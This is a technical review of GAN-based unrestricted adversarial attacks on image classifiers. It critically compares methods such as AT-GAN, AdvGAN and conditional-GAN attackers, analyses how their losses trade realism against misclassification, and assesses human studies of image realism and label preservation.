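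Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, object that the distance term stops the generator from making truly unrestricted examples and still doesn't guarantee that an image lies within a fixed distance of a realistic one. They are plainly right about the missing guarantee, since $L_d$ is only a penalty. How much the term restricts the generator is a matter of degree. With the MNIST weights, the generator can move quite far from a realistic image if f is hard to fool.

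### The white-box results

Wang and colleagues tested AT-GAN on four MNIST classifiers (A to D), with and without adversarial training. The most demanding defence was iterative adversarial training, which trains a classifier on examples from attacks such as PGD. Against model A with this defence, AT-GAN had a success rate of 91.4%, compared with 84.6% for Song and colleagues' latent search and 5.9% for PGD.

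Another version of the paper, which puts AT-GAN at 93.3% on the same model, reports these rates for all four classifiers with iterative adversarial training:

| Target classifier | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.0% | 5.9% | 10.9% | 93.3% |
| Model B | 9.2% | 36.2% | 24.4% | 96.0% |
| Model C | 4.7% | 9.6% | 10.9% | 91.2% |
| Model D | 49.8% | 81.1% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

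Without a defence, PGD reached 100% on model A and AT-GAN 99.6%, so the gap there appears only once the classifier has been hardened.

AT-GAN's 91.4% and PGD's 5.9% are not directly comparable, because only PGD had to keep every pixel within 0.3 of a test image. Iterative adversarial training hardens a classifier against that kind of change, and the 5.9% shows that this defence works near known images. The 91.4% was measured on images the defence was never meant to handle. Without the limit, PGD could replace one digit with another.

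AT-GAN's rate also depends on the assumption that each image's true label is the requested class y, which no pixel bound supports. Without such a bound, a generator could score 100% by always drawing the target class instead of y. Dunn and colleagues criticise Wang and colleagues for assuming that all their images kept the intended label without asking people to check.

The 10.9% in the Carlini–Wagner column probably understates the attack's strength, because Wang and colleagues fixed the constant c at 0.1, near the bottom of its useful range, instead of searching for a value for each image.

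Latent search is the closest comparison to AT-GAN, since neither method has to stay near a real image. Wang and colleagues' figure of 84.6% for latent search is the share of samples that fool f, so it presumably includes searches that failed within the allotted steps. Song and colleagues reported a similar 85.2% on another adversarially trained MNIST network, but they used human labels and left out failed searches. An attacker could restart a failed search, so AT-GAN's lead of seven points matters less than the fact that it rarely needs a second attempt and does no searching once trained.

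### "Unrestricted" and "non-constrained"

Wang and colleagues say the latent search is still limited because it looks for $z$ near a random starting vector $z^0$. They call AT-GAN's output "truly" unrestricted, and in the latest version of the paper they use a separate term for it, "non-constrained" adversarial examples.

The new term isn't needed, because any AT-GAN image that looks realistic, keeps its intended label and fools $f$ already belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$. Song and colleagues' definition of $\mathcal{A}_u$ does not mention a latent vector, and only their search stays near $z^0$. By the standard that Wang and colleagues apply to that search, AT-GAN is limited too, since $L_d$ ties each output to the original generator's image for the same $z$.

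Dunn and colleagues use "unrestricted" slightly more broadly than Song and colleagues do, to include unrealistic images if people can recognise their class.

### Conditional GANs that keep the discriminator

The idea of retraining a finished GAN as an attacker is older than AT-GAN. Tsai (2018), in *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs*, adds an attack loss to the ordinary conditional GAN objective and continues to train the discriminator:

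$$\min_G \max_D\ L_{\text{cGAN}}(G,D) + \alpha L_{\text{attack}},$$

$$L_{\text{attack}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[f(x'_n) \ne t]\; J(f(x'_n),\, t).$$

Here $x'_n$ is a generated image, J is f's classification loss, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the attack has failed and 0 if it has succeeded, so only failed attacks contribute. Without the indicator, the generator added spots to the top and bottom of 1s and 7s that were meant to be classified as 2s, which made them look more like 2s. The indicator removes the reward for making f more confident in an error it already makes. AdvGAN's margin loss does the same when κ = 0.

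Tsai attacked the adversarially trained networks in two public challenges set by Mądry and colleagues. A generator trained from scratch fooled the MNIST network 64.2% of the time, while the best perturbation attack in Tsai's comparison succeeded 10.4% of the time. On CIFAR-10, Tsai retrained an existing AC-GAN and reached 61.9%, against 52.9% for PGD. Tsai concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair because the GAN has no pixel limit, and that some of the CIFAR-10 images are unconvincing. These were targeted attacks, so the MNIST rate can't be compared directly with AT-GAN's. Each new target needs another round of training, even though Tsai describes the target as one of the generator's inputs.

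*Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial Net* (Yu, Song and Lu, 2019) proposes two designs that generate examples from noise. The first, CGAN-F, minimises $L_{\text{CGAN}} + \alpha L_{\text{fool}}$, where $L_{\text{fool}}$ is the loss of the classifier f on the target class. Training starts from an ordinary conditional GAN. Each source class has one fixed target, so a single generator might learn to make 0s that f classifies as 7s and 1s that it classifies as 3s.

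CGAN-F also changes the labels given to the discriminator. In most iterations, the discriminator receives generated images with the target label and real images with the source label. Yu and colleagues intend this to help the generator, but it also lets the discriminator separate the two groups largely by their labels. At regular intervals, one iteration uses the source label for both, which helps keep the images recognisable. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, CGAN-F did well when the source and target had similar outlines, such as a pullover and a coat, and poorly for pairs such as trousers and a sneaker.

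The second design, CGAN-Adv, separates drawing the image from attacking the classifier. One encoder feeds two decoders, the first of which draws an image x′ and the second a perturbation r. The final image is

$$x_f = \frac{x' + p\,r}{1 + p}.$$

With p = 0.25, the image has a weight of 0.8 and the perturbation 0.2. This weighted average also stops the sum from exceeding the permitted pixel values. The full loss is

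$$L = L_{\text{CGAN}} + \alpha L_{\text{fool}} + \beta L_m + \gamma L_{\text{recg}},$$

where $L_m$ controls the average size of r, and $L_{\text{recg}}$ uses the discriminator to check that $x_f$ still resembles the source class. The second check is important because even a small perturbation can wipe out a defining part of a picture, such as the holes in a sandal.

Yu and colleagues give $L_m$ as the average of |r| − c, where c = 0.23 is the smallest average size they will accept. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradient, so the printed formula is probably missing an absolute value or a maximum. Their results are consistent with such a lower limit, since an average of 0.23 times a weight of 0.2 is 0.046, and they report an average perturbation of about 5% of the maximum.

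CGAN-Adv's images looked better than CGAN-F's and preserved details such as patterns on shirts. It took 13 milliseconds to make an example, compared with 53 for FGSM on MNIST. Yu and colleagues say only that CGAN-Adv's success rate was high, so readers can't tell how often it fails or how much the better images reduced its success rate.

### How close to every sample?

Dunn and colleagues also fine-tuned a conditional GAN and kept its discriminator, but they had people check the labels. They began with a trained GAN because when they added the attack loss from the start, the gradients of the two losses came to point in nearly opposite directions, which severely hindered training.

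Dunn and colleagues mainly attacked Kolter and Wong's certified MNIST classifier. In the untargeted attack, people assigned 80% of the images that fooled the classifier to the intended class, close to the 88.8% that Song and colleagues found by the same kind of count. Dunn and colleagues repeated the test with a GAN that had no adversarial fine-tuning. Far fewer of its images fooled the classifier, and people assigned only 66% of those to the intended class.

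A generator whose weights can be changed also has an advantage when the defender responds. Dunn and colleagues alternated between fine-tuning a GAN against a classifier and training the classifier on 80,000 of the resulting images. The classifier learned to correctly classify nearly all the images it had trained on. But each time, a newly fine-tuned GAN produced new adversarial images, and in the early rounds more than 80% of its output fooled the updated classifier. The same pattern held 30 rounds later. By contrast, adversarial training quickly stopped Song and colleagues' search, which uses a fixed generator.

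On ImageNet, BigGAN, a large conditional GAN, fooled a classifier more than 99% of the time in an untargeted attack after 40 training steps. Targeted attacks were much harder. After about 100 steps, the classifier typically assigned just over 10% of the images to the chosen class. Even on MNIST, Dunn and colleagues never obtained an intended 0 that f classified as a 1. They ran each generator until f had assigned 200 of its images to the target class or 100 seconds had passed.

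## How does the bilevel loss balance realism against misclassification?

A generator that trains against both D and f has to trade realism against misclassification. The weight α on the realism loss sets how much realism counts in that trade-off, and researchers mostly choose it by trial. One small case has an exact solution, which makes it easier to see what α does and what a realism loss penalises.

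### Two levels

D reacts to whatever G produces, so a change to G also changes the discriminator that G will face. Write D*(G) for the best discriminator against a given G. Without AdvGAN's hinge term, the problem is

$$\min_G\ L_{\text{adv}}(G) + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}}(G, D^*(G)), \quad D^*(G) = \arg\max_D L_{\text{GAN}}(G, D).$$

The misclassification loss doesn't involve D, so the maximisation affects only the second term:

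$$L_{\text{adv}}(G) + \alpha \max_D L_{\text{GAN}}(G,D) = \max_D \left[L_{\text{adv}}(G) + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}}(G,D)\right].$$

With the log loss, then, the bilevel problem is the same as the minimax problem that Xiao and colleagues wrote down for AdvGAN.

This works only if G and D optimise the same quantity in opposite directions, and in practice they often don't. Xiao and colleagues trained with the least-squares loss, in which D minimises one squared error and G minimises another. The non-saturating loss, in which G minimises −log D(G(z)), also gives the two networks separate objectives. The problem is then properly bilevel, because D*(G) solves D's problem and G's loss is a different function of that solution.

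### The price of leaving the data

Since $L_{\text{adv}}$ doesn't enter D's problem, the best discriminator is the same as in an ordinary GAN, $D^* = p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}} + p_g)$. Let m be the average of the two distributions, so that the denominator is 2m. Putting D* into the log loss gives

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}} \log \frac{p_{\text{data}}}{2m} + \mathbb{E}_{p_g} \log \frac{p_g}{2m} = \text{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \| m) + \text{KL}(p_g \| m) - 2\log 2.$$

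KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of one density to another. The two KL terms add up to twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so $L_{\text{GAN}}$ equals 2·JSD − log 4, as in an ordinary GAN. If G minimises this loss by matching the data distribution exactly, f misclassifies its samples only at f's ordinary error rate. To raise that rate, G has to depart from the data distribution, which increases $L_{\text{GAN}}$ when the discriminator is ideal.

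Suppose the classifier f misclassifies 1% of the data. Call the inputs it gets wrong the error region, and let s be the share of its samples that the generator G places there. A 0–1 misclassification loss is 1 for each sample f gets right and 0 for each it gets wrong, so the average loss is 1 − s.

For any s, G keeps the divergence lowest by copying the data's own proportions inside the error region and outside it. The cheapest attack therefore invents nothing. It reproduces the kinds of image that f already gets wrong, only more often. The divergence now depends on s alone, and setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives

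$$\alpha\left[\text{logit}(s) - \text{logit}\left(\frac{0.01 + s}{2}\right)\right] = 1, \quad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The table gives the solution for three weights, along with D*'s accuracy on an equal mix of real and generated images and its score for an image in the error region.

| α | Share of samples that fool f | Accuracy of D* | D*'s score in the error region |
|---|---|---|---|
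| 0.5 | 0.85 | 92% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 72% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 52% | 0.19 |

The success rate s drops sharply between α = 1 and α = 2. Moving a small share of samples into a rare region adds about α·log 2 to the loss per unit of s, while the added misclassification subtracts 1. Above α = 1/log 2, or about 1.44, the move therefore raises the loss, and s stays at a small multiple of f's error rate. Below that value, the error rate has little effect on s. At α = 1, G would still reach s = 0.42 against a classifier with an error rate close to zero.

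At α = 1, D* gives a score of 0.02 to images that could have come from the dataset, because G produces them far too often. The realism loss compares distributions, whereas an attacker usually cares whether each image would pass inspection. Part of the conflict between realism and misclassification therefore comes from the choice of loss, and would remain even if every generated image were flawless.

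The same arithmetic applies to AdvGAN's published results. On MNIST model C, f classifies 99.1% of clean digits correctly, and the attack succeeds on 98.3% of perturbed ones. On an equal mix of clean and perturbed images, a discriminator that called an image fake whenever f mislabeled it would be right 98.7% of the time. An ideal discriminator would do at least that well, because it could work out the true label from the image. If AdvGAN's D was easy to fool while f mislabeled so many perturbed images, D must have been far from ideal.

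### What alternating updates leave out

Alternating updates treat D as a constant whenever they change G. To see what that ignores, write $\theta_G$ and $\theta_D$ for the two networks' weights and $L_G$ for G's realism loss. The full gradient of the realism term is

$$\frac{\partial L_G}{\partial \theta_G} + \left(\frac{d\theta_D^*}{d\theta_G}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L_G}{\partial \theta_D}.$$

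The first part is the direct effect of changing G. The second is the effect of D's reaction, and alternating updates drop it.

With the log loss, they lose nothing if D is fully trained. D maximises the same function that G minimises, so at the maximum $\partial L_G / \partial \theta_D$ is zero and the second part vanishes. With the other two losses, the second part usually doesn't vanish. The table below gives the share of samples that fool f, again for the classifier with a 1% error rate. Both results columns assume a fully trained D.

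| G's realism loss | α | D's reaction ignored | D's reaction included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Least squares | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Least squares | 4 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Non-saturating | 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

D's reaction makes some difference, but the choice of GAN loss matters much more. At α = 1, the attack succeeds 4%, 44% or 100% of the time, depending on which standard GAN loss G minimises. The least-squares penalty never rises by more than α/2 per unit of s, so at α = 1 it can't offset the gain of 1 from fooling f. A weight taken from a paper that used another GAN loss is therefore close to meaningless.

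Two techniques put the missing part back. Unrolling runs several training steps of D and differentiates G's loss through all of them, so that G's update anticipates how D will adapt. Its memory use grows with the number of steps. The implicit method instead differentiates the condition that D is at its optimum. Writing $L_D$ for the function that D maximises, it gives

$$\frac{d\theta_D^*}{d\theta_G} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 L_D}{\partial \theta_D^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 L_D}{\partial \theta_D\, \partial \theta_G}.$$

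Inverting that matrix of second derivatives is impractical for a large network, so *Revisiting GANs by Best-Response Constraint* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) replaces the second derivatives with products of first derivatives. On a toy problem, computing each gradient this way took about a tenth of the time and about a sixth of the memory that an unrolling method needed.

They tested it on ordinary image generation, with no classifier to fool. They measured the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, lower is better), which compares the features a standard network extracts from two sets of images.

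| GAN | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 49.0 | 42.2 | 57.4 | 44.2 |
| Least-squares GAN | 66.7 | 32.5 | 145.5 | 35.7 |
| SNGAN | 26.5 | 22.8 | 25.3 | 21.4 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the instability of GANs to the missing gradient term. For the log loss, this explanation is only partly right, because the term matters only while D is undertrained. The largest gains came with the least-squares loss, where the term remains even when D is optimal, which fits their explanation. But the baseline's FID of 145.5 suggests that its training had failed. Their algorithm also trains D for several steps before each update of G, which could improve results even without the added term.

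If G and D share one objective, the shortcut makes the approximate reaction term exactly the negative of the direct term. The two would cancel and G would learn nothing, so the experiments presumably gave the networks different losses.

The more recent *Bilevel Optimization for Adversarial Learning Problems* proposes a single-loop algorithm that avoids solving D's problem again for every step of G. It also gives a convergence proof and reports better FID for GANs.

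For an attack, an undertrained D probably matters more than the missing term. The weights of f are fixed, so the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ is always up to date, while D's gradient reflects what G produced earlier. A new kind of perturbation can therefore fool f immediately, but D penalises it only after being trained to detect it.

### When a tiny shift costs as much as static

A fully trained D would cause a different problem. Suppose the real data consist of a single point at 0, and G always outputs ε. For any nonzero ε, the two distributions don't overlap, so D* separates them perfectly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then at its maximum, log 2, whether ε is 0.001 or 1,000, and it drops to zero only when ε is zero. Its slope is zero everywhere else, so training against D* provides no gradient to move G's output toward 0.

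The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, is |ε| here, the length of the shift. A shift of 0.001 gives a distance of 0.001, and following the slope down always leads back towards the data.

This matters for adversarial examples because real images probably lie on a low-dimensional surface in the space of possible images. An invisible perturbation can push an image off that surface, and an ideal discriminator would then penalise it as heavily as static. In practice, a discriminator has limited capacity and its score changes gradually, so very small shifts tend to have little effect on the score, which is partly why it is usable as a measure of realism.

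Replacing the divergence with the Wasserstein distance seems like the obvious fix, but it has a cost of its own. Keep the 0–1 loss, let G move each real image x wherever it likes, and write d(x) for the distance from x to the nearest input that f gets wrong. The lowest possible total loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_x \min\big(1,\ \alpha\, d(x)\big).$$

For each image, G either leaves it unchanged, for a loss of 1, or moves it just far enough to fool f, for a loss of α·d(x). G therefore attacks exactly those images for which d(x) is less than 1/α. This is an ordinary perturbation attack with a size limit of 1/α, measured in the critic's distance, which is normally Euclidean distance between pixels. A perfect critic would therefore bring back the norm bound that the discriminator was supposed to improve on. Trained critics are imperfect, and may well measure realism better for that reason.

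### The gap in AT-GAN's theorem

The two-point example is also relevant to AT-GAN, whose distance loss $L_d$ keeps the attacking generator's images close to those of the original generator. Wang and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that if $L_d$ is below ε for every z and y, then the divergence KL($p_a$ ‖ $p_g$) between the two generators' distributions goes to zero as ε does. They use this to argue that AT-GAN's images are as realistic and diverse as real data.

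The proof uses a lemma that if two densities differ by less than ε at every point, their KL divergence goes to zero as ε does. It then relies on the assertion that if the two generators' outputs are within ε of each other, their densities are too.

The second step is wrong. If the original generator always outputs 0 and the attacking one always outputs ε/2, their outputs are within ε of each other, but the KL divergence is infinite for every positive ε. Image generators are close to this case because a network that turns 100 random numbers into 784 pixels covers only a thin surface in pixel space, and a slight shift can move that surface completely off its old position. The lemma also has a gap, since the KL divergence is infinite if the first density is even slightly positive in a region where the second is zero.

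A weaker result does hold. If we pair the two generators' images for the same z and y, and ignore the noise that Wang and colleagues add, each image is less than ε from its partner, so the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is also less than ε. This guarantees only that the pixels haven't moved far, which a norm bound would also guarantee.

The attack also mostly fails in the theorem's limit. As ε shrinks to zero, the attacking generator's images approach the original generator's, and f labels nearly all of them as it did before. The theorem doesn't help to determine whether AT-GAN's images look real, so that has to be tested by experiment.

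### Fixed weights

Most attacks add the losses with fixed weights. Dunn and colleagues started from a trained GAN because the two losses conflict. They measured this conflict by scaling both gradients to length 1 at each training step and taking their dot product. It approached −1, meaning the gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions, whereas for random vectors with as many dimensions it would rarely be further than 0.001 from zero.

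They conclude that the conflict makes joint training hard. Their images support this, but the measurement alone does not. At any minimum of a weighted sum, the weighted gradients cancel, so they point in exactly opposite directions. In the example with the 1% error rate, the loss from fooling f likewise falls by 1 per unit of s at the optimum, while the realism penalty rises by 1. A dot product of −1 can therefore mean either that training has failed or that it has reached a minimum.

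### Weights that change during training

A fixed sum also keeps rewarding G for improving a loss that is already low enough. Dunn and colleagues therefore multiplied the two losses after passing each through a function that flattens out:

$$L = s(L_{\text{real}}) \cdot s(L_{\text{attack}}), \quad s(l) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{l} & l \le 0 \\ 2 + l & l > 0. \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ denotes a function, not the share of samples as it did earlier. $L_{\text{real}}$ is the ordinary GAN loss, and $L_{\text{attack}}$ is a margin that becomes negative when $f$ misclassifies the input.

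By the product rule, each loss sets the weight on the other's gradient. When $L_{\text{real}}$ is 1 and f is still right by a margin of 2, the realism gradient has a weight of 4 and the attack gradient a weight of 3. Once f is wrong by a margin of 3, those weights fall to 1.05 and 0.15. The attack gradient's weight has dropped from three-quarters of the realism gradient's to about a seventh, without anyone adjusting a setting.

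Dunn and colleagues used a Wasserstein critic for the MNIST experiments, and adding a constant to all of the critic's scores doesn't change its loss. Zero is therefore an arbitrary place for the realism loss to start flattening out. This is a weakness in the design, because a drift in the critic's scores would change the balance between realism and misclassification even if the images stayed the same.

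With the product alone, the share of images that fooled f rose quickly to almost 100%, and the images became noticeably unrealistic. Dunn and colleagues then added an "attack rate" μ. At each step, G trains on the product with probability μ and on the ordinary GAN loss otherwise. On average, μ acts as another weight that someone has to choose, but it also guarantees D some steps without interference from f.

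On ImageNet, their targeted attacks typically cut BigGAN's Inception Score from 70 to 12. The score is high when a standard classifier labels each image confidently and the images cover many classes. Dunn and colleagues speculate that D would restore some of the lost realism if training continued, which is plausible because D had little time to adjust in about 100 steps. But adversarial images may reduce the classifier's confidence even when they look fine to people, so the drop to 12 may overstate the loss of realism.

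### Hard constraints

A constraint avoids the search for α by fixing one goal and optimising the other. Wang and colleagues first state AT-GAN's second stage this way:

$$\min_{G_{\text{attack}}}\ \|G_{\text{original}}(z,y) - G_{\text{attack}}(z,y)\|_2 \ \text{ such that } \ f(G_{\text{attack}}(z,y)) = y_t.$$

They then replace it with a weighted sum, because gradient descent can't directly enforce a condition on f's label for every z.

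In the earlier example, minimising the divergence while requiring at least 44% of samples to fool f gives the same generator as setting α = 1. The attacker can then specify a success rate instead of a weight with no obvious meaning. This is useful when the success rate is sensitive to α, as in that example, where raising α only from 1.32 to 1.55 lowers the rate from 20% to 10%.

Constraining realism is easy if realism means a small perturbation, because the generator can rescale its output to fit the limit, as Poursaeed and colleagues did. It is much harder if the discriminator D measures realism, because D's scores change as it trains. A minimum score such as 0.4 would require a different degree of realism every few steps.

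### Rescaling the gradients

Another approach is to balance the gradients directly, as *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) does with adversarial generative nets. These networks design patterned eyeglass frames that fool face-recognition systems when worn. The discriminator compares the generated frames with 16,680 images based on real designs. Its input excludes the face, so the realism loss covers only the part of the picture that the attacker controls.

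Updates alternate between D and G. For each update of G:

1. G produces frames from noise, and the algorithm places them on photographs of faces.
2. It computes two gradients with respect to the frames' pixels: $d_1$, which makes the frames more realistic, and $d_2$, which makes f more wrong.
3. It shrinks the longer gradient to the length of the shorter one.
4. It passes the weighted average κ$d_1$ + (1 − κ)$d_2$ back through G.

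Training stops as soon as the frames fool f. (The printed loss attaches κ to the fooling term, but in the algorithm a higher κ favours realism.)

Rescaling stops one loss from dominating the other just because its gradient is longer. If the fooling gradient is a hundred times as long as the realism gradient, D has almost no effect on their plain sum. After rescaling, with κ = ½, a small step along the average of the two gradients improves both losses unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. This holds for the pixels but not for G's weights, where a change that helps one pair of frames can harm another. If either gradient is close to zero, the method shrinks the other to match, so training slows down rather than favoring one loss.

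Rescaling the gradients discards the information carried by their lengths. In the example with the 1% error rate, G controls only the share of samples that fool f, and the two gradients oppose each other at every value between 0.01 and 1. Without rescaling, G balances where the fooling gradient and the weighted realism gradient have equal lengths. If the two gradients are rescaled to the same length everywhere, G moves all the way to 1 when κ is below ½, all the way back to 0.01 when κ is above ½, and not at all when κ is exactly ½. A real generator can move in many more directions, so the effect would be less stark, but the method still has no fixed trade-off between realism and misclassification. Much of the balance comes from stopping early, which takes the first frames that succeed, before further training reduces their realism.

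### Searching over several objectives

Multi-objective methods treat the losses as separate goals and look for solutions where neither loss can improve without making the other worse. *Balancing Image Quality and Attack Effectiveness in Computer Vision* (Areia, 2025) applies this idea to MOSA-GAN, a GAN with two discriminators. The first discriminator compares G's output with real photographs. The second learns the features of images perturbed by four existing attacks and pushes G to reproduce them. Training doesn't use the target classifier's loss, so G learns to imitate other attacks rather than to fool f directly.

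G combines the losses by maximising a hypervolume. For two losses $l_1$ and $l_2$, this is the area

$$(\eta - l_1)(\eta - l_2),$$

where η is a reference value 10% above the larger loss. If the losses are 1.0 and 0.5, η is 1.1 and the area is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Lowering the first loss by 0.01 adds 0.006 to the area, while lowering the second by the same amount adds only 0.001. The worse loss therefore gets six times the weight, and the ratio changes as the losses do.

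Areia also gives each discriminator a fixed weight and compares five settings on photographs of dogs. The fooling rate is the share of images that a classifier gets wrong, among those whose originals it classified correctly. The figures below are averages over four attacks and five classifiers. Lower is better for FID and LPIPS.

| Weight on realism / on attack features | Fooling rate | FID | LPIPS |
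|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 / 0.00 | 33.6% | 23 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 / 0.25 | 61.7% | 28 | 0.21 |
| 0.65 / 0.35 | 76.1% | 37 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 / 0.75 | 82.2% | 44 | 0.39 |
| 0.00 / 1.00 | 88.3% | 51 | 0.49 |

The chosen setting is 0.65 / 0.35. The thesis text reports an average fooling rate of 74.4% for it, slightly below what the table implies, and the headline figure of 89.63% is a maximum. The FID of 0.25 in the abstract is 25 on the usual scale. The choice looks sensible, because moving to 0.25 / 0.75 raises the fooling rate by only six percentage points and makes LPIPS about 50% worse.

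With no weight on attack features (first row), G still fools the classifiers 33.6% of the time. Those classifiers are about 96% accurate, so a generator that matched the data would fool them on roughly 4% of images. Much of the 33.6% is probably reconstruction error, with G redrawing the dogs badly enough to confuse a classifier. Some of the fooling rate in the other rows must also come from reconstruction error.

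All five settings also use the hypervolume, and Areia doesn't compare it with a plain weighted sum. The table shows a smooth trade-off as the fixed weights change, but no evidence that the multi-objective method finds a better one.

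## Do the results look real and keep their true label?

Researchers studying GAN attacks have asked people whether a generated image looks real, or what it shows. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other, because a generator that should draw an 8 can produce a realistic 3, or an 8 that is readable but looks fake.

When the perturbation is small, researchers usually assume that the true label hasn't changed and test only whether the example looks real, if they test anything. A fully synthesised example needs to be checked for both realism and its true label.

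### AdvGAN's photographs

Xiao and colleagues paired each of the 100 AdvGAN images that had fooled Inception v3 with its original photograph. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw each pair for two seconds, then chose the more realistic image with no time limit. Fifty workers made 500 choices and picked the adversarial image 49.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

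The reported uncertainty of ±1.96 points looks too small if it is meant as a 95% interval, since 500 independent choices would give about ±4.4 points. Even with the wider interval, from 45% to 54%, any visible difference would be slight.

A bigger worry is that careless workers would also produce a result near 50%. Xiao and colleagues don't describe any check for this, such as including a few pairs with an obvious flaw. Carelessness is common in online studies. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) invited 599 people to rate images from six more recent attacks. Before the study began, 221 of the people failed a colour-vision or comprehension test, and 25 more failed attention checks during it.

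The photographs were also an easy case. No pixel could change by more than 0.01, or about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale, and most attacks would be hard to see under that limit. Xiao and colleagues didn't show people FGSM or PGD images with the same limit, so the study isn't evidence that the discriminator made the images look more real. They didn't run a human study on MNIST, where AdvGAN's limit was thirty times larger.

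### Picking out the synthetic image

In a harder test of their latent search, Song and colleagues paired each adversarial digit with a random real one from MNIST and asked workers which was synthetic. For comparison, they also tested PGD, using the looser pixel limits (0.31 and 0.2) that give it a similar success rate. The table gives the share of pairs in which workers picked the adversarial image.

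| Certified classifier | Latent search | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | 76.8% | 92.9% |
| Kolter and Wong | 78.2% | 87.6% |

If workers guess whenever they don't spot the fake, a score of 76.8% means they spotted it in about 54% of pairs, compared with 86% for PGD. The synthesised digits are more convincing than heavily perturbed ones, but people can still tell them from real digits more than half the time. The PGD results also serve as an attention check, which the AdvGAN study lacked. They suggest that changes as large as AdvGAN's limit on MNIST can be easy to see, although AdvGAN's discriminator is meant to discourage visible changes.

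Song and colleagues didn't run the same test on ordinary AC-GAN digits, so some of the flaws workers noticed may have come from the generator rather than the attack. Poursaeed and colleagues did include unperturbed images when they tested their StyleGAN attack. Workers judged whether images were real or generated, with 2,400 images of each kind. They called 74.7% of StyleGAN's unperturbed images real, compared with 74.3% of those with altered noise variables and 70.8% of those with altered style variables. Changing the noise therefore had no measurable effect, while changing the style lowered the share by about four points, which is roughly three standard errors and so probably not chance. The study also included real photographs, but Poursaeed and colleagues don't report what share of those workers called real, so 74.7% is hard to judge.

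Zhao and colleagues ran a much smaller pilot, with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question. People thought 88% of the adversarial digits made against the random forest looked handwritten, but only 71% of those made against LeNet, the more accurate classifier. When they compared the two versions of a digit, they chose the random forest's as closer to the original in 87% of answers. The exact figures are imprecise with so few responses, but the difference fits the search having to move farther from the original to fool LeNet. People also found the changes more natural than FGSM's 78% of the time, though Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that FGSM's images depend heavily on the chosen ε.

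For text, they used 20 sentence pairs and got only four responses to each question. People judged that 78% of the sentences altered to fool the strongest classifier were grammatical, but that only 58% were similar to the original. The method relies on similarity to keep the true label, so the second figure raises doubt about whether the altered sentences kept theirs.

### Whether people see the intended class

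Song and colleagues had five workers label each generated image. The workers confirmed most of the intended classes, but in the attacks on the two certified classifiers, they accepted only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images intended as 1s. The next-lowest digit was 7, at 80.8% and 81.4%, while 8s reached 96.8% and 96.3%. Many of the rejected 1s may not be classifier errors, because if people read an image as a 7, a classifier that answers 7 is right.

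A little arithmetic shows why this happens so easily. Let e be the share of images in which the generator draws the wrong class, and q the share of correctly drawn images that f gets wrong. An attack keeps an image when f's answer differs from the requested class. If f nearly always disagrees with the request when the drawing is wrong, the share of kept images with the intended label is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,q}{(1-e)\,q + e}.$$

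Suppose the generator and the classifier f are each 99% reliable, so e and q are both 0.01. Then only about half of the kept images are real mistakes by f. If an attack raises q to 0.5 without changing e, that share rises to 98%. This fits the rise from 66% to 80% that Dunn and colleagues saw after fine-tuning.

An attack can also raise e, because turning the picture into a real example of the target class lowers the misclassification loss just as fooling f does. Only the other parts of the design, such as the limit on how far z can move, favour fooling f over changing the picture's true class.

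A majority vote can also hide disagreement among the workers. All five agreed on only about half of the images, though the share varied by dataset. Song and colleagues don't report how often all five agreed on ordinary test images, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from the attack. They chose digits and faces because Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 would have been more ambiguous for the workers.

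Poursaeed and colleagues, who had three workers judge each image, got much better results. The majority vote matched the intended label for 98.7% of the style-based images and 99.7% of the noise-based ones, over 4,800 images in all. The choice of classes, ten kinds of scene plus cars and cats, is probably part of the reason, because changing the furniture in a bedroom doesn't change its label, while adding one stroke can turn a 1 into a 7.

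Poursaeed and colleagues didn't repeat the label study for their other task, classifying celebrity faces as male or female, where it was needed more. They note that the attack sometimes removed men's beards or made women's faces more masculine. People would use those features to judge whether a face is male or female, so some of the classifier's "errors" may be reasonable answers about a changed face. Song and colleagues had people label their adversarial faces, which were based on the same source, and 91.1% kept the intended label.

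### AT-GAN's unchecked labels

Wang and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that AT-GAN's images are realistic. The first is a set of sample images, with red borders around those they consider unrealistic, including some of AT-GAN's. The second is a set of t-SNE plots, which place similar images close together on a flat map. They mixed 5,000 test images with 5,000 adversarial ones. With AT-GAN the classes formed separate clusters, as they do for real data, while with the other attacks the clusters overlapped.

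The plots are mild evidence that most AT-GAN images resemble their intended class. But Wang and colleagues judge the plots by eye and report no human labels for the images. A small stroke can also change a digit's class while hardly affecting its overall similarity to its neighbours.

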